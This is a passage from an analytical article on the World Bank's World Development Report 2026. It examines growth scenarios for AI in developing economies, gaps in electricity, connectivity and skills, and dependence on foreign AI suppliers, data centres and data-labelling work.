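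This is encouraging for governments, because they can do more about adoption in a few years than about the kinds of jobs people have. But the two causes are hard to separate, because a country whose firms get better at using AI usually also has more offices, more educated workers and better internet access.

The data behind the calculation are weak for developing countries. According to the source list that Nayyar and colleagues published with the report's code, they took exposure from American scores by Eloundou and colleagues and used Anthropic's September 2025 index of how people use its products. Anthropic doesn't offer its chatbot Claude in China, where people mostly use Chinese models, so the index can't measure Chinese adoption. The estimates also assume that adoption stays at its current level.

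In the scenario the World Bank team considers most likely, the share of people in developing countries who use AI grows more than tenfold by 2035. The gap with high-income countries still widens from 24 to 46 percentage points, because adoption there starts higher and has been growing faster.

Firms expect the opposite pattern. In the Bank's survey, the average firm in the six developing countries expected AI to raise its output by 11 percent within three years with the same number of workers, while American firms expected 7 percent. The firms in developing countries were also less certain, with expectations ranging from 2 percent if AI develops slowly to 21 percent if it develops fast. Managers who have used a technology less may overestimate it, but these firms may also have more to gain if they are further from the best ways of working. The 11 percent amounts to about 3.5 percent a year,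 over four times the boost to growth in the World Bank team's most optimistic scenario.

### The best case

To show what the productivity gains would mean for growth, the team added them to estimates of potential growth, the rate at which an economy can grow when its workers and capital are fully used. The baseline is poor. Potential growth in developing economies was 5.9 percent a year in the 2000s, and Kose and Stamm expect an average of 4.1 percent in the 2020s, according to the World Bank's June outlook. (Their group of developing economies is slightly wider than the Bank's usual one and includes some rich countries, such as Kuwait.)

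In the most optimistic scenario, AI raises potential growth by 2.4 points in advanced economies and 0.8 points in developing ones. The last three rows of this table work out what that would do to total output over ten years:

| | Advanced economies | Developing economies |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth without AI | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Yearly growth with AI | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Output after ten years without AI (today = 100) | 113 | 149 |
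| Output after ten years with AI (today = 100) | 142 | 161 |
| Extra output because of AI | 26% | 8% |

An extra 8 percent would greatly benefit countries with billions of people, but AI would also slow their catching up with advanced economies. Over the decade, output in developing economies would rise by only about 13 percent relative to output in advanced ones, compared with about a third without AI. Population also grows faster in most developing economies, so income per person would catch up more slowly than total output.

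The average hides the countries with the worst prospects because China and India account for much of it. Other developing economies are on course to lose nearly a decade of catching up with advanced-economy incomes, according to the World Bank's *Highlights from Chapter 1* (2026), and the shocks since 2019, including the current energy crisis, have made this worse.

The best case for advanced economies also seems far-fetched. An increase of 2.4 points a year is more than twice the estimate that Kose and Stamm call optimistic, and more than electricity added. The team presents it as an average for the 2020s, but more than half of the decade was over when the report came out. If AI had no effect before 2026, it would have to add six points a year for the rest of the decade to raise the average by 2.4. The scenario makes sense only for a ten-year period in which AI has its full effect from the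 start.

Gill's most hopeful sentence on growth is about the whole world. In the foreword, he writes that AI could help lift global growth to its strongest pace since the 2000s. This appears to draw on the third of three scenarios in the World Bank's June outlook, which run from 2026 to 2039:

- AI adds 0.6 points a year to productivity growth, the middle of the estimates in the literature.
- AI adds 1 point a year.
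- AI brings global productivity growth to about 2.7 percent a year, a repeat of the best ten years on record.

Global potential growth was 3.6 percent a year in the 2000s and is heading for about 2.2 percent in the 2020s. An extra 0.6 or 1 percentage point would raise it to about 2.8 or 3.2 percent, still below the 2000s rate. Only the third scenario would raise it above that rate, and most of the increase would come from advanced economies. Kose and Stamm assume equal productivity gains in rich and poor countries, which they call "especially optimistic" for the poor ones. In the World Development Report's best case, growth in developing economies would remain one percentage point below its rate in the 2000s.

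### The worst case

In the World Bank report's foreword, Gill writes that even "the worst-case estimates" suggest developing economies' potential growth would rise above its average in the first half of the 2020s. Chapter 4 gives a low estimate for advanced economies, with growth rising from 1.2 to 1.3 percent a year, which matches Acemoglu's figure. A chart in that chapter also includes a low scenario for developing economies, but the text gives no figure for it.

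In the best case, developing economies get a third of the increase in growth that advanced economies get. If the proportion is the same in the worst case, AI would add roughly 0.03 percentage points a year to growth in developing economies. Growth of 4.1 percent would still round to 4.1 percent, and output after ten years would be about 0.3 percent higher, which is hardly a lifeline. Growth might not even rise above its recent average, because potential growth has been falling for two decades, and a further fall of a tenth of a point would more than cancel the gain from AI.

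Gill may instead have been thinking of the least optimistic scenario in the World Bank's June outlook, in which AI adds a noticeable 0.6 points. But that scenario isn't a worst case, since it uses the median of published estimates. In the newsletter by Albert and colleagues, Stamm writes that this median is for the United States, and describes all three scenarios as "illustrative upper-bound exercises".

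Neither calculation includes the harm AI could do. The formula multiplies three positive numbers, so it can't produce a loss. It leaves out the losses of a country whose call centres lose contracts to American chatbots, or one that pays more for electricity because data centres use so much. Investors' hopes for AI have also pushed share prices to record levels, and Kose and Stamm mention the danger of a bubble. If it burst, developing economies could lose exports and investment even if their own firms had never used AI. Gill lists several such dangers in the foreword, but the promise about the worst case doesn't account for them.

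### Growth from supplying the AI industry

Some developing countries already earn money by selling AI equipment, a gain that the productivity formula doesn't cover. Goods that go into AI systems, such as chips, electronics and parts for data centres, rose from about 13 percent of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17 percent by the end of 2025. The leading exporters among developing countries are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand, in that order.

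World Development Report 2026 puts developing countries' share of exports in this trade at about half in its overview, but at between a third and 39 percent in chapter 4, depending on which goods count. The lower figures are more trustworthy because the chapter explains its definitions. Either way, a few countries with established electronics industries get most of the business, and economies that sell mainly crops or textiles gain little from it directly.

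### A model of the Polish economy

The formula also leaves out the wider effects of a task becoming cheaper, such as changes in wages and prices and people moving between jobs. To include these effects, a World Bank team built a model of Poland called MANAGE-AI. It is a computable general equilibrium model, which represents households, firms and government with equations and adjusts prices until supply matches demand in every market. Economists run such a model year by year with and without AI, and the difference between the results is the estimated effect.

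MANAGE-AI sorts what firms use into a "hardware" bundle of physical labour and machines and a "software" bundle of human thinking, AI and other digital tools. AI can replace people within the software bundle, but the two bundles depend on each other. For example, a warehouse with better planning software still needs drivers and forklifts to move goods, and may need more of them if it wins new customers. In the model, AI can therefore reduce demand for clerks while raising demand for manual workers.

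The World Bank team reports that AI could raise Poland's GDP noticeably above its normal path, mainly through higher productivity, but that some of the gains are lost for good if adoption comes late. It also finds that information technology, finance and professional services would make up a larger share of the economy, while the shares of manufacturing and trade would stay about the same. Many people would have to change jobs, and the economy would cope better the more easily they could do so. Employment and wages could both fall in routine office work.

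The team gives no figures for any of this, so readers can't tell whether the gain in GDP is closer to 1 percent or 10 percent. Poland is also a high-income country with a large services sector and good internet access. A laid-off clerk there can apply to other offices and collect unemployment insurance in the meantime. In a country where most people work on farms or for themselves, a laid-off clerk would have a harder time finding similar work.

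## Electricity, internet access, skills and institutions as preconditions

Developing countries are likely to gain less from AI than rich ones, mainly because they use it less. The World Development Report 2026 attributes much of this low use to a lack of complements. Every AI tool needs complements such as power, a device and a user who can judge its answers. Adapting a tool to a particular place requires others, such as data in the local language.

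Fixing one problem often reveals another. The Thai clinics where poor lighting led an eye-screening tool to reject many of the nurses' photographs also had slow internet. Uploads that had taken seconds in the laboratory took more than a minute, which held up the queue. One clinic lost its connection for two hours in a day. When the software rejected images, nurses went back to reading patients' written histories and sent home those who seemed unlikely to be ill.

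The gaps are widest in low-income countries:

| | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with access to electricity, 2023 | Under 50% | Nearly all |
| People who use the internet, 2024 | About 25% | 93% |
| Adults who own a mobile phone, 2024 | 63% | 95% |
| Price of a typical smartphone, as a share of monthly income | About 60% | About 4% |
| Price of a basic fixed broadband subscription, as a share of monthly income | 29% | About 1% |

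Access is much better in middle-income countries, where nearly everyone has electricity. In upper-middle-income countries, 95 percent of adults own a phone. But only about half of people in lower-middle-income countries use the internet.

### Electricity

Without power, phones run flat, and routers and servers shut down. A small model can run offline, but the device it runs on still needs electricity. A charged phone can keep working through a short power cut, while a school's desktop computers turn off.

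In Sub-Saharan Africa, 32 percent of rural schools lack regular electricity and 68 percent lack consistent internet access. World Development Report 2026 dates these figures to 2024 but cites a 2023 UNESCO publication. A grid connection doesn't guarantee a steady supply. About three-quarters of firms in Sub-Saharan Africa report power cuts, as do half of those in South Asia and in Latin America and the Caribbean.

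The cost of power lines is only part of the reason. Many governments make state-owned utilities sell power to rural households below cost and promise to refund the difference, but the refunds often come late and many customers don't pay their bills. Suppose a unit of electricity costs 15 cents to supply, the household pays 5 cents and the government refunds another 5. The utility loses 5 cents on every unit, so it connects fewer villages and supplies them for fewer hours to limit its losses. A lasting solution therefore has to address prices and subsidies as well as construction.

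The World Bank and the African Development Bank lead Mission 300, which aims to connect 300 million people in Africa to electricity by 2030. It had connected more than 50 million by June 2026, according to the World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026). *Mission 300 flips the switch for 50 million Africans* (Moodley, 2026) reports that these people live in 40 countries.

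The count began in July 2023, so the programme took three years to reach a sixth of its goal, connecting about 17 million people a year. Connecting the other 250 million by the end of 2030 would take about 55 million a year, more than three times as many. Progress may speed up, because large energy projects take years to deliver results and 36 countries have now adopted national plans to remove obstacles. But Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026) reports that the total includes people connected by projects the banks approved before the programme began. Some of the 50 million would probably have got electricity anyway.

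### Internet access and phones

Tools that run in the cloud don't work without an internet connection. Average connection speeds are below 25 megabits per second in low- and lower-middle-income countries, compared with more than 300 in high-income countries. A slow connection hardly affects a chatbot's text answers, which use very little data, but it delays a clinic that uploads scans.

Worldwide, 3.4 billion people don't have mobile internet access. About 300 million of them live beyond the reach of a mobile broadband signal, so more masts would help fewer than one in ten of those without access. The other 3.1 billion have a signal but remain offline, partly because of the cost. For remote places, World Development Report 2026 recommends satellite services and networks that several companies share. To lower prices, it recommends competition and foreign investment, which helped to spread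 cheap mobile data in India.

Devices are a large part of the cost. Some small AI services, such as Ask Viamo Anything, answer ordinary phone calls, so users don't need a smartphone. In low-income countries, such a service could reach up to 63 percent of adults on their own phones, while a chatbot that needs the internet could reach only about a quarter of the population. More than a third of adults would still have to borrow a phone to use the service.

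Small models can run offline on a smartphone, but only one with plenty of memory. Even a typical smartphone costs about 60 percent of a month's income in low-income countries, more than many people can afford.

Governments can make phones cheaper by cutting taxes on them. Kenya abolished its 16 percent value added tax on handsets in 2009, and purchases then more than tripled, according to a 2011 study by Deloitte and the mobile industry's association, GSMA. Mobile phones were already spreading quickly, so the tax cut probably explains only part of the increase. Removing a tax of that size lowers the price by about 14 percent at most, so a phone that costs 60 percent of a month's income would still cost about 52 percent.

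Letting people pay for phones in instalments also helps. Giving phones away is less reliable. When researchers in Tanzania gave women smartphones, the women's households consumed more, but most of the women sold or lost the phones within a year.

Women in low- and middle-income countries are 13 percent less likely than men to own a smartphone and 12 percent less likely to use mobile internet. A review of 76 studies found that men were about 16 percent more likely to use generative AI in 2025. Even with equal access, some tools may work less well for women. In a 2018 test by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph was wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Companies the researchers publicly named greatly reduced their errors within months, while competitors they hadn't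 audited did not.

### Skills

Chatbot users must be able to tell whether an answer makes sense. A farmer who gets planting advice, for example, has to know the land well enough to notice when the advice doesn't fit it. Voice services help people who can't read to use a chatbot, but not to judge the answers.

Teachers are often in the same position. In an OECD survey that included five lower-middle-income countries, 51 percent of teachers in those countries had used AI in their work during the past year, 77 percent said they needed training in it, and 43 percent had received some. The survey covered no low-income countries.

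The World Bank team warns that AI courses may achieve little for adults who never learned to read, calculate and reason well. Most ten-year-olds in Sub-Saharan Africa can't read a simple text, so much of the work has to happen in primary schools. The team recommends methods that don't depend on AI, such as detailed lesson plans and grouping children by what they can do instead of by age. Schools with little money can teach about AI within existing subjects, for instance by discussing a chatbot's false claims in a social studies class. The skills gap will take longest to close, because a child who starts school in 2027 won't look for a first full-time job until about 2040.

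### Institutions

Institutions include laws, government agencies and how organizations operate. A hospital may leave a good diagnostic tool unused if nobody knows who is liable for the tool's mistakes. Many government offices also have little digital work for AI to improve. Only 38 percent of developing economies have a website where citizens can use government services, compared with more than 80 percent of advanced ones.

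Some obstacles come from payment systems and business rules rather than from AI itself. Many AI companies accept only card payments from businesses that want access to their models, but in low-income countries 8.5 percent of people have a debit card and 1.8 percent a credit card. In Ethiopia, a new firm needs an office lease to get a tax number, which shuts out people who run an online business from home. Ethiopia has passed a law to change this, but by March 2026 the government had not issued the rules to carry it out.

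Removing such obstacles costs little compared with building a power grid, though the benefits may be modest. A Tunisian law gave eligible start-ups tax exemptions, simpler customs procedures and easier access to foreign currency. These start-ups were 18 percentage points more likely to survive than others. But they added only 2 workers on average, compared with 1.8 at other start-ups, so the law seems to have helped firms survive more than it helped them grow.

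### Whether better foundations lead to more use of AI

People in richer countries have better electricity and also use chatbots more, which doesn't prove that one leads to the other. Liu and Wang, whose estimates of ChatGPT adoption the World Bank team uses, therefore allowed for differences in income per person. People still used chatbots more in countries with:

- faster internet and wider access to electricity
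- higher literacy and more years of schooling
- more effective governments and better regulation.

This correlation makes the team's explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it. A country that has good schools for its income may also have a good grid and a capable government, so it is hard to tell which matters most. Something else, such as how many people live in cities, could also influence all of them. The study also measured how much people use chatbots, not whether they benefit.

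A trial in Mali provides firmer evidence on a narrower point. According to the World Bank team, community health workers were more than twice as likely to complete the minimum number of home visits when their mobile app was made more reliable. This supports the view that people make good use of a tool they can depend on. But the trial changed the app, not the power supply or the network, and the team doesn't describe the app as AI, so the result doesn't show how much a new power line would increase the use of AI.

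### What adapting AI requires

Besides these foundations, countries that want to adapt AI to local conditions have other needs, the most basic of which is data, because a model learns from the examples it is trained on. About 61 percent of the training data sets on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, are in English. In tests of 16 African languages, models were about 45 percentage points less accurate than in English and French. Those tests date from early 2025 or before, and newer models probably do better. In 2025, researchers in Mali were getting increasingly good results in the country's 13 official languages.

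How well AI works in a language depends more on the amount of digital text and audio available than on the number of speakers. Swedish and Catalan have plenty, while Hausa, which 94 million people speak in Nigeria, does not. Dialects can also reduce accuracy. When researchers replaced a single key word in formal Arabic sentences with its Egyptian equivalent, one leading model's accuracy fell from 94 to about 65 percent.

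Most African languages have less than ten hours of audio recordings that developers clearly have the legal right to use. In Malawi, a partnership between the World Bank and the country's research network signed 15 agreements with media companies and government agencies, and quickly increased the supply of good recordings in Chichewa from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The cost was under $10 per hour of audio, according to a preliminary estimate. Researchers can use the recordings for noncommercial work, but start-ups will need a paid licence, which the partnership is still developing.

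Volunteers and governments are also filling gaps in language data. Masakhane, a network of hundreds of researchers, linguists and engineers, has built open data sets in dozens of African languages. The Indian government's BHASHINI initiative does similar work for Indian languages and has made public records easier to use. Volunteer projects rarely have steady funding, which is one reason the World Bank team argues for public grants.

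The need for computing power depends on how much a developer wants to change:

- **Connecting a model to local documents** leaves the model itself as it is. Buenos Aires did this with its WhatsApp chatbot Boti, which guides residents through more than 1,300 government procedures.
- **Fine-tuning** adjusts a model with a small, specialized data set so that it does a particular task better.
- **Continued training** adds knowledge from a large new data set. Nearly 200 specialists from 15 countries made Latam-GPT in this way from Meta's open model Llama 3.
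- **Training from scratch** takes the most data, computing power and talent. The Indian company Sarvam AI got more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months to do it.

Sarvam AI got its chips through the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that also offers cheaper computing to start-ups, small businesses and researchers. Most developers elsewhere will rent computing power from cloud companies, and governments can help by negotiating discounts or giving out vouchers.

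Small countries could also share a data centre. World Development Report 2026 says in its overview that the African Union has jointly financed regional centres, but it cites the Union's 2024 AI strategy for this, and chapter 7 mentions only common African rules for data, so it is unclear whether any such centre exists.

Cheap computing power is of little use without people who can work with it. Only 31 percent of African universities offer a programme dedicated to AI, and in many developing countries university and vocational courses are five to ten years out of date. Start-ups also struggle to raise money. In many African countries most investment comes from abroad, and a disproportionate share goes to founders with foreign connections. The World Bank team suggests that governments invest alongside private funds or guarantee part of a loan, which would bring in more lenders but leave taxpayers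 with some of the losses.

### The policy matrix

Chapter 7 of the World Bank report ends with a matrix that sorts these policies by path. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Policy area | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Cheap electricity, internet access, affordable devices | Modern grids, faster networks | Large-scale clean power for AI |
| Data | Digitized public records | Shared data by language and industry | Data for frontier research |
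| Computing power | – | Cloud vouchers, shared computing | Domestic data centres |
| Business environment | Simple registration, foreign investment, help in finding suppliers | Same | Same |
| Innovation | – | Research grants, incubators, public contracts for small firms | International research partnerships |
| Basic skills | Early schooling, teacher training, lessons about AI | AI courses for adults, regular curriculum updates | Same |
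| Advanced skills | – | Better vocational and university courses, retraining | Frontier research programmes |

A dash means a country doesn't need the policy yet. Firms that use ready-made chatbots, for example, don't need local data centres. World Development Report 2026 recommends that low- and lower-middle-income countries put most of their effort into the adoption policies in the short to medium term. A country can be in two columns if, say, it has a group of advanced financial technology firms but few villages with electricity.

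The rows of the matrix depend on each other. Lessons about AI achieve little in a school without power, and a data centre brings few benefits without trained engineers. World Development Report 2026 therefore recommends that governments treat the matrix as one system and work first on whatever holds them back most.

That is sensible, but the matrix doesn't help them identify it. It has no costs, target levels or expected benefits, and it doesn't rank the policies within a column. Rural broadband and teacher training are both under "Adopt", for example, so a minister who can afford only one can't tell from the matrix which to choose.

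### Whether small AI can do without the foundations

In the foreword, Gill writes that AI can solve important problems even where electricity is unreliable and internet service is poor. But according to Chapter 3, even tools designed for poor places need a minimum of power and connectivity, without which "other complements will not matter". The overview recommends that developing countries keep investing in electricity, internet access and education "first and foremost".

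These statements are compatible if small AI lowers the requirements without removing them. World Development Report 2026 recommends using tools that fit what people already have while building the foundations. It concedes in chapter 3 that this approach limits how much AI can do and for how many people. It also says that countries can skip a single product, as many did with landline telephones, but can hardly skip an earlier general-purpose technology such as electricity. In practice, small AI will first reach people who have a phone, a way to charge it and a signal, and many of the poorest people lack at least one of these.

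This supports the view that a poor country should pay for the basics first. Electricity keeps vaccines cold and lets children study after dark, and literacy is valuable whatever happens to AI. A government that invests in them takes much less risk than one that buys tools few researchers have tested.

But small tools often cost so little that cancelling them would fund little infrastructure. Providing Rori to a million students would cost $5 million a year, at the projected $5 per student. If connecting a household to the grid cost $1,000, the same sum would connect 5,000 households. Cancelling the tutor would hardly speed up electrification, and students would have to do without it in the meantime.

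The choice is harder within a single budget. An education ministry could instead spend the $5 on lesson plans and teacher coaching, which also work in schools without phones. It would have to compare how much children learn per dollar from each option, and its only evidence on Rori would be one small trial.

Data centres conflict most directly with basic needs, because they require electricity that villages and schools lack. World Development Report 2026 asks governments in countries with such shortages to "balance" the two, but doesn't say how much of either they should give up.

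## Dependence on a few AI suppliers, and where the UAE and Saudi Arabia rank

A country can have reliable electricity and a literate population and still depend on foreign companies for AI. The World Bank team imagines a software developer in São Paulo building an app that helps small farmers identify crop diseases. She uses a tool from the American company Anthropic to write code and one from Mistral AI in France to write reports. Her app uses a model from DeepSeek in China and runs on servers rented from a cloud company. Any of these suppliers could raise its prices or withdraw its product, and a foreign government could forbid any of them to serve her.

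### From minerals to applications

The World Bank team describes AI as a chain of layers, each of which depends on those before it. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Layer | What it supplies | Who controls most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Gallium, rare earths and tantalum for chips | China (99% of gallium, 69% of rare earths), Democratic Republic of Congo (52% of tantalum) |
| Chip-making machines | Equipment that prints the finest circuits | ASML in the Netherlands |
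| Chips | Processors and memory | Nvidia and AMD in the United States (design), TSMC in Taiwan (manufacture), Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea (memory) |
| Data centres | Computing power, often rented out as cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle in the United States, Alibaba and Tencent in China |
| Models | The trained systems behind chatbots and other tools | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China |
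| Applications | Chatbots, diagnostic tools, farm advice | Developers in many countries |

The team names 17 leading listed companies, of which 11 are American and two are Chinese. A few small economies matter because each controls a step that only it can do. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs at least $220 million.

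Developing countries are strongest at the start of the supply chain, but mining alone gives them little bargaining power. Gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore that aluminium comes from. Guinea has the world's largest bauxite reserves but lacks the plants to process the ore, and in 2022 it sent 81.5 percent of its bauxite exports to China. China therefore produces almost all of the gallium. Indonesia banned bauxite exports in 2023 to encourage smelting at home. This is one way to move up the chain, but it also requires power plants, roads and ports.

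Countries can also enter the chip industry by making older types of chips, which cars, household appliances and factory equipment use in large numbers. The machines that print them cost between $5 million and $90 million. Malaysia spent decades assembling, testing and packaging chips before it began making older types. In August 2025 the Malaysian company SkyeChip launched the first advanced AI chip designed in the country. The World Bank team presents this as a path for other countries, but few have had decades to build such an industry.

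### What it costs to compete

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to spend about $775 billion on infrastructure in 2026, more than the $681 billion Argentina's entire economy produced in 2025. That spending equals about 2 percent of American GDP, roughly the share that went into railways in the 1860s. The World Bank appears to have counted all capital spending by the five companies, which would include Amazon's warehouses, so the amount for AI alone is probably somewhat lower. It would still be far more than almost any government could afford.

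Keeping up is also quickly becoming more expensive. The hardware in Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer as of June 2025, cost more than $7 billion, and hardware costs for the leading machines have been growing 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, a leading machine would cost $48 billion three years later.

The leading companies have advantages besides money. A company with a popular model can use data from its users to improve the model and attract more users. Chip factories get better with experience, so a newcomer starts with higher costs. Skilled people move to where the best employers are, and investors follow them.

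Such investment booms can also end in a crash. American telecommunications companies laid so much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s that only 2.7 percent of it was in use when the industry crashed in 2002. A similar crash in AI could leave cheap computing power for others to rent, but it could bankrupt a supplier that a ministry depends on.

### Cheap to use, but not secure

Concentration also makes AI cheap for everyone else, because serving one more customer costs the leading companies little. Developers can rent computing power by the hour, and open-weight models put pressure on companies that charge for theirs to keep prices down. Partly for these reasons, the number of AI projects on the software platform GitHub grew from about 150 in 2011 to more than 206,000 in 2025. India had more AI activity there than any rich country except the United States, partly because of its large population.

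A company that owns several layers of the chain can be good for customers. Suppose a chip maker, a cloud company and a model developer each mark up their costs by 30 percent. A service that costs $1.00 before the markups then sells for about $2.20. A single company that owns all three layers and adds 30 percent once could charge $1.30. But it could also refuse to sell chips or cloud services to its competitors, or charge them more, and raise its own prices once they had left the market.

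Open models are the best protection against this, and the World Bank team worries that companies will release fewer of them. Its chart of "notable" new models, meaning roughly the most advanced, cited or widely used ones, gives these shares for open models:

| Year | Share of notable new models that were open |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 24% |
| 2019 | 46% |
| 2020 | 56% |
| 2021 | 53% |
| 2022 | 45% |
| 2023 | 50% |
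| 2024 | 39% |
| 2025 | 40% |

The share rose in 2023 and was flat in the latest year, although the chart's title calls the decline since 2020 steady. That decline is also measured from the peak, and the share in 2025 was still well above its 2018 level. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer open models if the total number of models is growing.

Companies' current behaviour is a better reason for concern than the trend in the chart. Meta released several strong open models but kept its newer Muse Spark to itself. Companies tend to give technology away when doing so earns them more in a related business than they lose in sales, and that calculation can change. A country can keep a model it has already downloaded, but the model will fall behind newer ones. This matters a great deal for fraud detection and cyberdefence, where criminals may be using the latest models, but little for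 a tool that sorts court documents.

Governments can cut off access too. Since 2018 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips, requiring companies to get official approval before selling them to certain buyers. China has restricted exports of rare earths and banned exports of the technology for processing them, though it suspended several of its latest measures until November 2026. Countries that use open models still face this risk, because running a model for millions of people takes chips or cloud services that one of the major powers controls.

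Countries can come under pressure without a ban or even a threat. During the dispute over genetically modified crops around the turn of the century, states with close ties to the European Union tended to ratify an international biosafety agreement early, while those closer to the United States ratified it later or stayed out. The World Bank team sees a similar pattern in Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain. When the report came out, 14 countries had joined, and most of them relied on the United States for defence and trade. India and the Philippines were the only developing countries that had joined.

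The team also cautions against blaming too much on geopolitics. A health worker without a charged phone gains nothing from access to the world's best chips. This is surely right for the poorest countries, but a middle-income country that runs its tax system or hospitals on foreign AI has much more to lose.

### Interoperability or sovereignty

In the foreword to the World Bank report, Gill advises against "AI sovereignty" in the sense of building every layer at home. He recommends buying from suppliers in several countries and making the parts interoperable, so that a government can replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

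His models are UPI in India and Pix in Brazil, national systems for instant payments. In each system, banks and payment apps follow common technical rules, so a shopkeeper can take money from a customer who uses a different bank and app. If the app gets worse or more expensive, the customer can switch to another and still pay the same shops. UPI handled about 70 percent of India's digital payments by volume in the 2023–24 financial year, and more than 12 billion transactions in December 2023.

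An interoperable AI service would work in a similar way. A ministry would keep its documents and records in a standard format under its own control, and its chatbot would send questions to a model through a common interface. To change models, the ministry would redirect the questions. Lower switching costs would limit how much a supplier could raise its prices. If leaving a supplier costs the ministry $300,000, the supplier can raise the total bill by almost that much before the ministry would save money by leaving. Reducing the switching cost to $20,000 would limit the increase to just under $20,000.

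The comparison with payments has limits, however, because two language models can answer the same medical question differently, while a payment of 100 rupees is the same whichever app sends it. The ministry would have to test the new model on local languages and cases, and might have to repeat any fine-tuning. UPI is also a public system that India built and runs itself, so it is as much an example of national control over one important layer as of open competition.

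Interoperability also only helps a government switch among suppliers that already exist. A government that uses three American models has three companies competing for its business, but a single decision in Washington could affect all three. It could add a Chinese or French model, but it has few alternatives for advanced chips, nearly all of which depend on machines from one Dutch company. The World Bank team acknowledges in chapter 6 that mixing suppliers from different countries can cause technical problems and expose a buyer to conflicting laws. Gill's approach therefore protects best against price rises and discontinued models, and least against export controls.

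#### The case against building everything

The World Bank team gives three reasons why full sovereignty would disappoint most developing countries. A local data centre often doesn't make a country independent, because it still runs on foreign chips and software. If a foreign company operates the centre, the laws of that company's home country may also give investigators there access to the data. Building at home also creates political trouble, because residents object to data centres and a government that has promised sovereignty can't move the project abroad as a company might.

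The third reason is scale. Chips, models and applications become cheaper per user when companies can sell them worldwide. If each country builds its own, costs rise for everyone, and they rise most for small countries, which have the fewest users to share them.

#### The case for national or regional AI

Supporters of national AI have good arguments too. Export controls show that access to AI can depend on another government's foreign policy. A country that only rents AI may never train the engineers it needs to judge or replace what it rents. National and regional projects also serve languages that global companies have little reason to support. Latam-GPT and SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages, sometimes do better than the largest global models in the languages they serve. Local data centres can make AI tools respond faster, and they help a country keep sensitive records under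 its own laws.

Some of the most vocal support for sovereign AI comes from companies that would profit from it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has said that "every country needs sovereign AI", and countries that build their own will probably need Nvidia's chips. Amazon sells a "European Sovereign Cloud". But companies that rent out AI from abroad also benefit when a government decides against building its own, so commercial interest doesn't settle whether a country should build it.

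The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. Sovereignty can mean complete self-sufficiency, which hardly any country could achieve, or control over a few important parts. World Development Report 2026 recommends a middle way, combining open models with computing power shared between neighbouring countries. A group of small states could then split the cost of running a model that no foreign company can switch off. They would still have to buy the chips abroad and agree on who hosts the data centre, whose laws apply and who gets priority when it is full.

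It probably makes sense for most governments to secure their own data first, and then the ability to run an open model for services that must not stop. For less critical services, they can use whatever is cheapest, as long as they can get out of the contracts.

### Who bears the costs of data centres and data labelling

Data centres need electricity around the clock and usually water for cooling. The World Bank report includes a projection that the electricity used by all data centres worldwide, not only those running AI, will double by 2030. Where electricity is short, the extra demand can raise prices for other users or cause more power cuts. Cooling systems that use less water often need more electricity, so a dry country with a weak grid may have no good way to cool its data centres.

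People who live near data centres have begun to oppose them. In the Malaysian state of Johor, the fastest-growing data centre hub in Southeast Asia, residents have protested over pollution and water. Data centres have met similar opposition in Brazil and Mexico. In the United States, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth more than $156 billion in 2025. Opponents there complained about electricity bills, noise and pressure on the grid.

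Governments still often pay to attract these projects. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies and data centre operators, and Uzbekistan offers tax exemptions and cheap electricity. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours, so each cent off the price of a kilowatt-hour costs the utility or the taxpayer about $8.8 million a year. Countries that compete for the same investor may end up giving away most of the benefit. Investors also take a risk, because they can't move a data centre once it is built, and a government can then raise taxes or change the rules. Those who fear this may commit less money or stay away.

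AI companies also depend on people who label data. These workers tag images, rate answers and mark violent or abusive text so that a model can learn to recognize it. Some workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2.00 an hour in 2023 for work that included disturbing material. The World Development Report 2026 describes this as barely above the minimum wage of about $1.20. That is accurate for the lowest rate, which was 10 percent above the minimum, but the highest rate was two-thirds above it.

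The bigger problem may be that these workers have little power over their pay. A few companies, such as Scale AI and Sama, hire from a huge global pool of workers. Economists call this monopsony, a market with so few buyers of labor that they can hold down wages. Workers also face late payments, sudden closures of the platforms they work through, and contracts that send disputes to courts in other countries. Fairwork, which rates working conditions, reviewed 16 online work platforms and found that none met its basic standards.

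Content moderators, who remove violent and abusive posts, do similar work. In 2023, Kenyan moderators sued Meta and Sama, alleging that exposure to such material without proper psychological support had left workers with post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety. The World Bank team correctly describes these diagnoses as allegations in the overview, but writes in chapter 6 that the lawsuit "found" them.

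A country that raises its labour standards on its own may lose the jobs, because companies can move this work cheaply. Rules that apply to the company buying the data, wherever the workers live, would be harder to avoid. The rich countries where most of these companies are based would probably have to set those rules.

### The claims about the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia can afford more than most countries in the World Bank report, and newspapers in both presented the report as an endorsement. Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption*, a Gulf News story of 7 August, called the UAE a global leader in AI. A week later, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks among world’s top 10 for private AI investment* (2026) attributed that ranking to the World Bank.

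The Bank took its investment and talent rankings from the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of statistics from Stanford University. That report drew its talent figures from other sources.

#### Investment

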